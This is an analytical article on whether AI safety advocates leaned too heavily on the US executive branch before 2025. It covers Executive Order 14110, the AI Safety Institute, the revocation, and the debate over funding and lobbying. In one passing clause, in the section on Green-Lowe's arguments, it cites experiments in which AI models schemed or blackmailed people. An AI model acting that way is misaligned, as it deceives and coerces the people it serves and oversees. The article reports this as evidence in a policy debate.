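# Did AI safety advocates rely too heavily on the US executive branch before 2025?

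## The executive route to AI policy, and what "too heavily" would mean

Between 2022 and January 2025, most US federal policy on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence came from the president and the agencies under him. Congress passed no comprehensive law on AI. The Biden administration obtained promises from companies, issued an executive order and opened a small testing institute in the Department of Commerce. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his Commerce Department renamed the institute that June.

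People who fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI, here called "AI safety advocates", had placed much hope in these measures. They form a loose network of funders, think tanks, campaign groups, fellows and officials. The revocation raised the question of whether they had been strategically wrong to work so much through the executive channel, meaning the president's staff, executive orders and federal agencies, without a new act of Congress.

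### From ChatGPT to the revocation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, had studied the techniques behind modern AI for decades with little notice before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release made that work a national priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*.

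On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted voluntary commitments. These included testing security before release and sharing information about risks, according to the summary in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues, and the administration promised to pursue bipartisan legislation alongside further executive action.

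President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, and more than half of them covered topics such as civil rights, workers, immigration, privacy, health care and the government's own use of AI. The parts closest to AI safety advocates' concerns were in section 4. Two days after the signing, during an AI safety summit in Britain, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would evaluate the most advanced models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly its first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

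This was fast by Washington standards. Shivaram reported for NPR, in *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, that the whole series of actions took place within about six months. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, told her that this speed was part of Biden's legacy. Shivaram wrote that Congress was still moving at its usual pace.

Trump's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, as the news site NOTUS noted in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation Before Trump*. Within hours of his inauguration he had rescinded 78 of Biden's executive actions, according to OPB's *Trump is signing a flurry of executive orders. Here's how those work* (2025). One of them was the AI order, which had been in force for just under fifteen months. Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 revoked it, according to the note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.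 Three days later Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025), which instructed three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's.

### What a president can do alone, and what a successor can undo

A federal measure can take several legal forms. The times in this table are rough.

| Form | Who makes it | Time needed | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, usually at an administration's request | Weeks | Any company that made it, at any time |
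| Executive order | The president | Weeks to months | Any later president, at once; Congress, where the order rests on power that Congress delegated |
| Office inside an agency | The head of the department or agency | Days to months | The same department, under any later head |
| Regulation | An agency with rulemaking power from Congress | Often a year or more | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress; the courts |
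| Appropriation | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Normally once a year | Congress, most simply by not renewing it |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Often years, if it passes at all | Congress, through another statute; the courts, if it violates the Constitution |

An executive order can bind private companies, but Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service (the research staff of Congress), that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated to him. Drafting follows a procedure that President Kennedy set down in 1962. The budget office circulates a draft, agencies comment on it (commonly over at least three rounds), Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the president signs. A president who skips these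 steps faces no legal consequence.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, shows how far this power reached. In section 4.2, its strongest provision, Biden used the Defense Production Act, an existing statute on supplies for national defence, to have the Commerce Department impose a reporting duty within 90 days. Companies had to tell the government about the training and security of their largest models and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The duty initially covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Section 13 made the order subject to available appropriations and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. Biden could make companies report, but he could not give agencies new money or stop a successor from withdrawing the duty.

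Regulations take longer to make and to remove. Once an agency has finalised a regulation, a new administration must go through rulemaking again to change or repeal it, as Maeve Carey of the Congressional Research Service explained in November 2016, quoted in beSpacific's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* An unfinished regulation has no such protection. Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. A rule still at the proposal stage on inauguration day would have been hardly safer than the order itself. Congress can also use the Congressional Review Act to repeal finished rules from an outgoing administration's last few months, as the law firm Gibson Dunn points out in *Tools of Transition*. Agency guidance has even less protection, because a new president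 can have agencies withdraw it immediately, according to the legal analysis reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* The guidelines that Biden asked NIST to write are guidance of this kind.

Congress normally establishes a body and its tasks in one law, called an authorisation, and funds it in another, called an appropriation. AISI had an appropriation but no authorisation. NOTUS reported that it was running on $10 million that Congress had provided in March 2024. Codification, which means writing an existing office or duty into a statute, would have supplied the missing authorisation. It would also have prevented the president from abolishing the institute by himself. As the Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) explains, the Constitution does not let a president repeal or amend statutes alone.

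Trump's second administration has since used an executive order too, which the next president will be able to revoke just as easily. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs the Treasury to work with the departments of defence and homeland security on the secure deployment of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift in emphasis from AI safety to AI security.

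### Who created the AI Safety Institute

The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI legislation, said in late 2024 that AISI came from an administrative change at agency level, and that the department could alter or eliminate it by the same means. The primary documents support this account. Press accounts often credit Executive Order 14110 with creating AISI instead. NOTUS, for instance, wrote that Biden had created the institute "by an executive order".

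The Federal Register text of the order does not mention an AI Safety Institute. Section 4.1 gives the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, set out procedures for red-teaming and help make test environments available. It does not specify which part of NIST should do the work. The drafters were willing to name new bodies elsewhere in the order. Section 12 establishes a White House AI Council, and section 4.3 orders the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board.

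The Commerce Department itself founded AISI. *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), a press release of 1 November, announced that the department "will establish" the institute through NIST to support the responsibilities that the order had assigned to the department. The next day, NIST (2023) presented the institute as part of its response to the order. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that it had "established, staffed and stood up" AISI.

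The press version is still partly right, because the political push came from the White House, and the press release's title cites the president's direction. Commerce took the legal action and probably did not need the order to do so, since Congress had already given NIST work on AI standards in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

Because of this legal history, the revocation in January 2025 cancelled the order's tasks but left the institute in place. Fortune (2025) noted this a month later but still judged AISI "effectively done for", because the administration reportedly planned to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. A week after that, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said that the institute was still working on the national security side of frontier models and that no company had withdrawn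 from its voluntary commitments.

An office of this kind is fragile because it can be closed without a president signing anything, and a budget cut aimed at its parent agency can gut it almost by accident. But revoking an executive order does not automatically end it, and a new administration that finds it useful can keep it. AISI's later troubles therefore need an explanation separate from the revocation.

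### Four questions inside one

Advocates relied too heavily on the executive branch if shifting some of their effort to Congress, the states, other countries or public opinion would have produced more protection overall, counting whatever the executive measures achieved while they lasted. Someone can believe that advocates relied on it too heavily and still think the executive order was worth having. Whether they did depends on four questions, each of which requires different evidence.

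Staff numbers, grants and lobbying records are better evidence of where advocates concentrated their effort than the list of federal gains. That list suggests they focused on the executive branch, but it leaves out unsuccessful work, such as a year spent on a bill that dies in committee. The Center for AI Policy was also asking Congress to authorise AISI in late 2024, together with leading AI developers. It also matters whose choices are being judged, because Biden and his staff decided to issue an order, while advocates controlled only their own people, money and time.

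Relying on the executive branch could have caused the losses of 2025 in two ways. Legally, a president can revoke a predecessor's orders. Politically, the association with Biden may have turned Republicans against AI safety itself, putting at risk things that the revocation did not legally affect. The legal explanation is beyond dispute for Biden's AI order but much weaker for AISI. The political one is harder to judge. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked many Biden orders at once, opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy, so it is weak evidence of a considered view on AI safety. But Trump issued a separate AI order three days later, which shows that the subject was not an afterthought.

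If a measure would never have existed without the executive branch, its disappearance in 2025 put advocates back where they would have been anyway. The loss from relying on the executive branch would then be anything more lasting that they failed to build in the meantime, along with any backlash.

The next question is whether a better route was available. Comprehensive federal legislation looks like a poor candidate, since the December 2024 report of the House task force on AI implicitly ruled it out, according to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025). A narrow bill to codify AISI is more plausible because it had sponsors in both parties. State legislatures and foreign governments were also options. Critics of the executive route need to specify which alternative they mean, because the case for a comprehensive statute depends on different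 facts from the case for a two-page authorisation.

Advocates could have known from public sources in 2023 that a later president can reverse an executive order. In March 2021, Richards had described executive orders as impermanent "absent action by Congress". Biden had reversed major Trump policies by order on his first day in office, an example the Congressional Research Service uses in its note on executive orders and presidential transitions. But nobody could know who would win the next election, or whether Congress would pass even a small AI bill before then.

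The answer to that last question can make the ex post and ex ante verdicts differ. The ex post verdict is based on how things turned out, and it depends heavily on the fact that the order lasted less than fifteen months. The ex ante verdict is based on what advocates could know when they chose, including the real possibility that Biden or another Democrat would win in 2024 and keep the order in place. Ex ante, it is fairly easy to defend accepting executive measures that a willing administration was offering. Any neglect of codification is harder to excuse, because advocates could have started early on a bill without forecasting who would win.

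## The arguments that it was an error, and the replies

When Biden signed Executive Order 14110, some people who feared AI concluded that they had been too pessimistic. One writer in the effective altruism movement, which is about doing the most good with one's money and career and produced many AI safety advocates, argued in late 2023 that stories of AI catastrophe had usually assumed humanity would pay little attention. He thought events had refuted that assumption, and the order was one of his main examples. He believed that recent language models had prompted most of the new attention and that his own community's lobbying had contributed little. He estimated a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He advised advocates to worry less about whether regulation would arrive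 and more about its quality.

An advocate who believed this forecast had little reason to spend 2024 looking for Republican co-sponsors. The revocation counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because the forecast runs to 2035. The people who now call relying on the executive branch an error disagree with the 2023 optimist and with one another.

### Going around Congress

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which has since closed. Writing as Mass_Driver, he made his case in 2025 in a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, and in exchanges with readers. He had a direct stake in the argument. The first post was partly an appeal for donations to the Center, and later ones blamed the field's funders for neglecting lobbying and paying, by his estimate, three researchers for every advocate.

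An executive order, he argued, is by definition not bipartisan. Advocates who want to avoid alienating Republicans should find some who will publicly endorse a proposal before anyone enacts it. If legislators refuse, advocates have to accept that, however short the time seems, because trying to bypass Congress predictably backfires before long. Biden's order offered little in return for that risk, since a company could have reported that its model looked dangerous and still released it. Serious protection needed further measures, and acting without Congress made those harder to pass.

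The claim about bipartisanship is true by definition only in the sense that one person signs an order. Whether any Republicans would have publicly welcomed this one is a question of fact, and there was some cooperation between the parties to build on. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Key Takeaways* on the order cited joint work by the Democratic senators Schumer and Heinrich and the Republican senators Rounds and Young as a sign that the parties could collaborate on AI.

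Green-Lowe's talk of an end-run also presupposes that Biden defied a decision by Congress, but in October 2023 Congress had not said no. The Senate was in the middle of a series of expert forums on AI, and the White House had promised to pursue legislation alongside executive action. Legislators may still resent that Biden acted before they did.

It is also unclear whether it was advocates who bypassed anyone. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Biden's adviser Bruce Reed, credits Reed with leading the work on the order. It traces his motives to a belief, shared by Biden, that Big Tech had become arrogant and that Washington had shielded it from the consequences. If Reed would have produced an order without the advocates, their choice was mostly about what went into section 4.

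The most important factual premise is the prediction of a backlash, but Green-Lowe does not supply the evidence about Republican opinion needed to support it. The timing is plausible, because Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution gave her *Testimony for a Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024) to a House subcommittee on 20 March 2024, less than five months after the signing. But Green-Lowe himself said that even in 2025, the Republican staffers he met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting for the Trump administration to take a position.

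He is on firm ground about the order's weakness, since the reporting duty gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release.

A reader replied that many people believed Congress would do nothing significant soon, which makes executive action attractive to anyone who thinks time is running out. The reader also argued that a reporting requirement can work without a power to block, because a company that must disclose bad results has a strong incentive to have fewer of them. The reader thought the order had also drawn attention to safety evaluations inside the companies and had made it respectable to discuss regulating how models are trained as well as how they are deployed.

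The incentive to fix problems before reporting depends on who receives the report. In an interview available on Audioboom, Ben Buchanan, then Biden's AI adviser, said that the reports would go to the Commerce Department and that AISI's standards would shape their contents. The public would not see them. So the incentive came from officials who could read a worrying report and press the company or take the problem to Congress. It would weaken under officials who did not care, even if the reports were still legally required.

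The argument about Congress is stronger, partly because Green-Lowe half accepts it. He told the same reader that his organisation's strategy was mainly to get legislation written, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis. He urged legislators to pass it at once but was not especially optimistic that they would. If Congress was unlikely to act anyway, the order could do less damage to the prospects for a law. Suppose a serious follow-up law had a one in ten chance of passing, a number invented for illustration. Even if the order destroyed that chance, the expected loss would be a tenth of the law's value, and modest benefits from reporting might outweigh it. Green-Lowe's best answer would be that the chance rises sharply after a disaster, and that the hostility Republicans learned in 2023 might last until then.

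He eventually retreated to a narrower claim, that more bipartisan advocacy would have been good and could hardly have done harm, whatever one thinks of working with a single party. That claim is about how advocates should have used additional money and time, so someone can accept it and still be glad of the executive order.

Advocates were also unsure what to ask Congress for. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how best to respond to AI. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe considers this caution outdated. He thinks that requiring a developer to consult an insurer, an auditor or a regulator before deploying a billion-dollar model would clearly be better than having no rule. But some of the evidence behind his confidence, such as experiments in which models schemed or blackmailed people,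 is more recent than the order, so caution was easier to defend in 2023 than in 2025.

### Regulating too early

Seven weeks before the revocation, Anton Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) argued that advocates had used the political opening created by ChatGPT to seek binding rules when they should have used it to build institutions. Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA, was criticising his own field.

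The political opening came before most of the dangerous capabilities existed. Rules against future dangers impose burdens at once and bring benefits later, if at all, so advocates need vivid warnings to justify them. Policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but Leicht thinks the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. He gives the example of engineered pathogens, which left some decision-makers with an exaggerated sense of urgency. Advocates who had relied on the subject lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models added limited biological risk.

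Binding proposals also unite opponents, who then stay organised. Leicht pointed to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its critics largely continued to oppose it even after its sponsors made real concessions, and Leicht expected them to act faster next time.

He argued that safety institutes gained many of the same benefits with almost none of this downside. They gathered expertise, met little resistance when they were founded and would speak with authority when the risks became concrete. He thought it would have been more prudent to spend the period building, funding and protecting them, and writing them into law. He admitted that AISI had fared worse than most because the Biden administration set it up alongside more contentious policy.

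Leicht's examples fit poorly with the idea that advocates should have gone to a legislature. SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act, two of his main cases of costly early regulation, both went through legislatures, while the institutes he praises came mostly from governments acting on their own authority. He objects far more to how much advocates sought than to which branch they sought it from. His objection counts against the executive route mainly where that route tied a popular institute to an unpopular order. Biden could probably have had the institute without the order's other 36 pages, since Commerce founded AISI itself and companies had promised pre-release testing months before the order.

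Codifying AISI would have protected it from a president without making it powerful. Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* points out that NIST has no authority to make or enforce rules. A short statute that wrote AISI into NIST would therefore have left it dependent on the goodwill of the companies it tested.

Leicht also described when his argument would fail. If dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, without an earlier warning that prompts politicians to act, waiting for a better moment is a mistake. And if advocates believed that 2023 was their only chance, he thought they should arguably have pushed harder. So part of his disagreement with them is about how AI will develop, which events in Washington before 2025 can't settle.

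In February 2025 Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that advocates could not simply repeat their earlier approach. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates did, and added their own cautious conclusions. Leicht's best example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister at the time, whose meetings with prominent advocates led to the UK AISI and the first international summit. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought. The experts had public records that any aide could look up, and AI safety had a reputation as Biden-era tech regulation.

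Leicht looked for other sources of leverage and found little. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but ranked other issues far above them. The cause was partisan enough for Republicans to punish, but Democrats had not embraced it enough for a future Democratic majority to revive it. The remaining option was what Washington calls Secret Congress, the deals that the parties strike on matters few voters notice. Those deals need policies that take little political capital, and Leicht thought that most safety demands would take a lot.

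If expert briefing worked only while politicians were ignorant about AI, then advocates' access to the White House in 2023 was going to be useful for only a limited time. That is a reason to have used it quickly, but an equally good reason to have used it to get something that would outlast the access.

Leicht and Green-Lowe both doubt that the order was worth the political capital it used, but they would have used that capital in opposite ways. Green-Lowe wanted advocates to press Congress immediately for binding rules, with sponsors from both parties, and he thought this could do no harm. Leicht believes that pressing for costly rules does harm no matter who sponsors them, because it uses up advocates' credibility and gives their opponents practice. SB 1047 is evidence for his view, since by his own account it had vocal supporters from across the political spectrum and still provoked lasting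 opposition. Green-Lowe also advises getting Republican names on a proposal first, whereas Leicht says that bipartisan support "has to be bought" by giving up parts of the agenda.

Both could have supported the bill to codify AISI, since it carried little political risk and Green-Lowe's Center was already lobbying for it. If advocates erred by giving such a bill too little attention, the size of the error depends on whether Congress would have passed it.

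Others have concluded that advocates should not have concentrated on either branch. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, a 2026 essay, compares the field's years of policy work to Chamberlain's appeasement. Its author asks whether opponents would let any worthwhile safety policy pass if even SB 1047 met such resistance. Leicht had already argued against building a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He granted that some advocates saw the elite strategy as finished, but he worried that a mass movement would deliberately bring on the politicisation he wanted to avoid.

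### Whether the contents did the damage

Just after the 2024 election, Dean Ball, who later advised Trump's White House and was the main author of its AI Action Plan, instead blamed what he called "everything is everything" liberalism, the habit of using every government measure to advance nearly every priority of the administration. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, he wrote that this approach had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, some so strongly that they wanted to disband AISI. His main example was NIST's framework for managing AI risk, which recommends that developers and corporate users of AI discuss equity, civil liberties and the planet with a long list of outside groups. Ball did not mind this as voluntary advice, but he objected when state bills began to treat it as a minimum standard for compliance.

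On this account, a narrow executive order about catastrophic risk might have escaped the hostility, while a broad bill in Congress would have attracted it. Executive Order 14110 was indeed broad. It included passages on civil rights and immigration that AI safety advocates had little reason to want and no power to remove.

But Republicans and free-market critics disliked the narrow parts as well. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Republicans and industry saw Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting duty, as an overreach. *Trump’s AI order*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the voluntary commitments as deals with elite firms that helped to "cartelize and steer development". A shorter order would have removed one grievance, but at least these two objections would have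 remained.

### Taking what was on offer

The first defence of the executive route is that nothing better was available. Before the 2024 election, Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance?* observed that AI policy was "particularly vulnerable" to a second Trump term because the White House had made it without Congress. A defender can accept this and still argue that fifteen months of reporting were better than none, and that turning them down would not have produced a statute.

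Defenders also argue that the administration was preparing for its successors. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), Buchanan told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that Biden's team had laid a foundation for a technology that would arrive after they left office. He said AISI was meant to set up the next team for success, "whether it was us or someone else". Klein asked why nearly everything had been voluntary if AI was so momentous. Buchanan replied that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts, and that it can see a technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028.

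Buchanan was defending his own record. The uncertainty he cites is a good reason not to write detailed rules into a statute, but a poor reason to leave an institute unprotected when it is meant to continue under the next administration, whoever wins.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. He arguably counted the network of safety institutes and the export controls on chips among the results. He has an interest in the comparison, since Open Philanthropy funds work on these risks. However, he was comparing quiet work with splashy public communications, while Green-Lowe's complaint is that too little of the quiet work went into persuading legislators.

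Rob Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, gave the most detailed account of how an office without a statute might last. Reich is a political philosopher whom Stanford lent to AISI from April 2024 until just before the inauguration. He said that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute and that it lived on "couch change" from the department's budget. This overlooks the $10 million that NOTUS reported. He thought the institute was protected because its work on biological weapons and cyberattacks was as useful to Trump as to Biden, and because companies wanted an outside tester so that they could say they were not evaluating themselves. Neither reason depends on which party governs. But Reich spoke in March 2025, seven weeks into the new administration, and he already worried about general staff cuts. He also shared Green-Lowe's view that advocates should have dramatic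 policies ready for the aftermath of a catastrophe, and said that too few people were working on them.

Defenders' boldest claim is that executive measures set precedents that even opponents reuse. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to check a new frontier model for cyber risks. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* had described the plan in May 2026 as the quiet revival of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials once mocked. Saif Khan, a former Biden technology adviser, called the new scheme functionally identical to the old one in Politico's *Trump’s AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026).

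Khan has an obvious interest in the resemblance, and it is only partial. Trump revived voluntary testing but not the compulsory reporting duty. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) notes that his order explicitly prohibits a licensing scheme. According to Politico, the National Security Agency and other defence agencies took over reviews that NIST had handled, a change Khan himself regretted. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the order as proof that the opponents of regulation were still in charge.

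Biden's precedent may also not have caused any of this. In *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to AI safety, attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities alarmed the government. On that account, model capabilities mattered more than lobbying. If Transformer is right, advocates deserve less credit for the precedent and less blame for the backlash, because the association with Biden did not stop Trump from adopting a similar policy sixteen months into his term. The change would also fit Leicht's advice to wait until the risks are tangible, and the 2023 optimist's expectation that rules would tighten as models improved.

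Trade groups expect the voluntary testing scheme to set a precedent for stricter rules. One lobbyist told Politico that measures like this "typically only get tighter", and NetChoice, a trade association, feared that a later administration would make the testing mandatory. A president who inherits a voluntary scheme can tighten it as easily as Trump discarded Biden's reporting requirement.

Ball and Buchanan have since agreed, in a joint 2026 New York Times article summarised in The Week's *AI*, that AI safety should not be a partisan issue and that Congress could take sensible steps immediately.

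## Counts of people and money: where the effort went

No published count seems to break down AI safety advocates' effort by branch of government. The nearest substitutes are a 2025 headcount of the field, press reports about one fellowship programme, and the grants of the field's largest funder.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe made the headcount in 2025 to support his complaint that the field neglected lobbying. He went through the websites of US organisations working on AI governance (the rules and institutions around AI, rather than the engineering of safer models), checked some staff on LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation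 mostly did. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one, and was confident that the true ratio lay between three and four to one.

Green-Lowe left out technical researchers, people who recruit or raise funds for the field, and most professors. He also left out the ten employees of his own Center for AI Policy, which was about to run out of money, and the 22 at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. Including those last two groups would barely change the ratio. Adding the Center's staff to the advocates lowers it to about 3.1, and then adding Epoch's to the researchers raises it to 3.4. A bigger weakness is that he made what he calls a "snap judgment" about who belonged in the field and kept the list of names semi-private, so outsiders can't easily check the borderline cases.

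Researchers also brief officials, which makes it harder to count researchers and advocates separately. Green-Lowe adjusts for this by supposing that each of 200 researchers spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. That subtracts the equivalent of 20 researchers and adds the equivalent of 10 advocates, leaving about 180 researchers to 65 advocates. The result depends heavily on the assumption about effectiveness, since a researcher whose draft reaches the president's staff may achieve more than a full-time lobbyist.

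One reader agreed with Green-Lowe but still thought research very important, because the field lacks good enough answers about what to ask for. Another reader of his series said many people think it more plausible to find a cheap technical solution that companies would then adopt than to outlobby an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. That reader found neither this argument nor Green-Lowe's conclusive and wanted both approaches funded, but doubted that many technical researchers and political campaigners could do each other's jobs. Green-Lowe partly concedes that policy researchers would also have trouble switching to advocacy, since he describes the best advocates as extroverts and says researchers seldom are. If he is right, advocates could not simply have sent two hundred analysts to Capitol Hill in 2023.

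Even an exact ratio of researchers to advocates would not show that AI safety advocates favoured the executive branch over Congress. An analyst who wrote about NIST's guidelines and one who wrote about a Senate bill both count as researchers, and a lobbyist who met only agency officials counts as an advocate. Green-Lowe also excluded government employees, although much of the work with the executive branch went through them. He counted after the revocation, so his figures only roughly describe the field in 2023.

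### The Horizon fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) came closer to a count by branch. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Horizon's first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work on Capitol Hill or in the federal government.

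Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who led on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows were at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

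Congress appears at least as prominently as the executive branch on this list, and the critics Politico quoted worried mostly about legislation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its fellows might help write the laws governing those companies. Less than three weeks before Biden signed the order, advocates were being publicly criticized for having too much influence in Congress.

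Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, test applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that welcomed candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks but also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Some hosts also played down the connection. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research.

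If these replies are accurate, counting fellows overstates how much advocates were doing in Congress. A fellow in Rounds's office was an expert working for Rounds, not someone hired to campaign for an AI safety statute. The same caution applies to fellows in the agencies.

Later figures are larger but no easier to divide between Congress and the executive branch. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, as well as others at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. That count appears to run into 2025. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to recommend the institute to donors, gives a total of more than 50. Subtracting the fifteen fellows placed with members of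 Congress from that total would not give the number in the executive branch, because the rest includes fellows at think tanks and perhaps on committees, and the two counts may have different dates.

### RAND and a few well-placed advisers

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, had people working on both branches. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and served in Biden's White House. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could choose how to spend both grants.

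That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI to several policy groups. According to Politico, he said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he stressed that it was not a RAND report. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Green-Lowe later wrote that advocates wasted an opportunity in the spring of 2023 because they had no concrete policy to offer Congress and no political network to support one. Alstott's email shows advocates had at least one concrete policy, though probably not the network.

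RAND had more success with the White House. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a letter citing a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contained the reporting duty (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. He was hostile to RAND and accused it of helping the administration censor Americans, but his account of the drafting mostly repeats Politico's.

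According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described its work on the executive order as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND as saying that it exists to do research and share it with policymakers. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and to "a key executive action" he expected from the White House within days. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if his colleagues did the drafting.

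The effect of RAND's drafts on the order is harder to judge, since Bruce Reed led the work and agencies would normally have commented too. Alstott's six recommendations may have appeared in the order because he wrote them in, or because the White House reached similar views by itself.

Ben Buchanan's appointment shows even more clearly how little money it can take to gain access. Matheny brought him into the White House from CSET under the same 1970 personnel law, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He helped design the controls on chip exports to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so a list of grants for influencing the White House would leave him out. Critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy (renamed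 Coefficient Giving in November 2025) had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan said he followed every legal and ethics rule and reported only to Biden and the senior White House staff.

### What the money shows

Most of the known grants went to research and staffing. Besides CSET and RAND, the recipients included Horizon, which received $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to start and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The same couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, run both foundations. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a May 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI, received $5.2 million in late 2022.

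Lobbying received much less. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, who went through funders' public grant lists in 2025, found that less than 2% of the money for AI safety went to groups that lobby directly. Allowing for unreported grants, the employee guessed that the share was about 2.5%, or some $20 million a year, but was 90% confident only that it lay between 1% and 15%. The employee put the field's total spending between $400 million and $2 billion.

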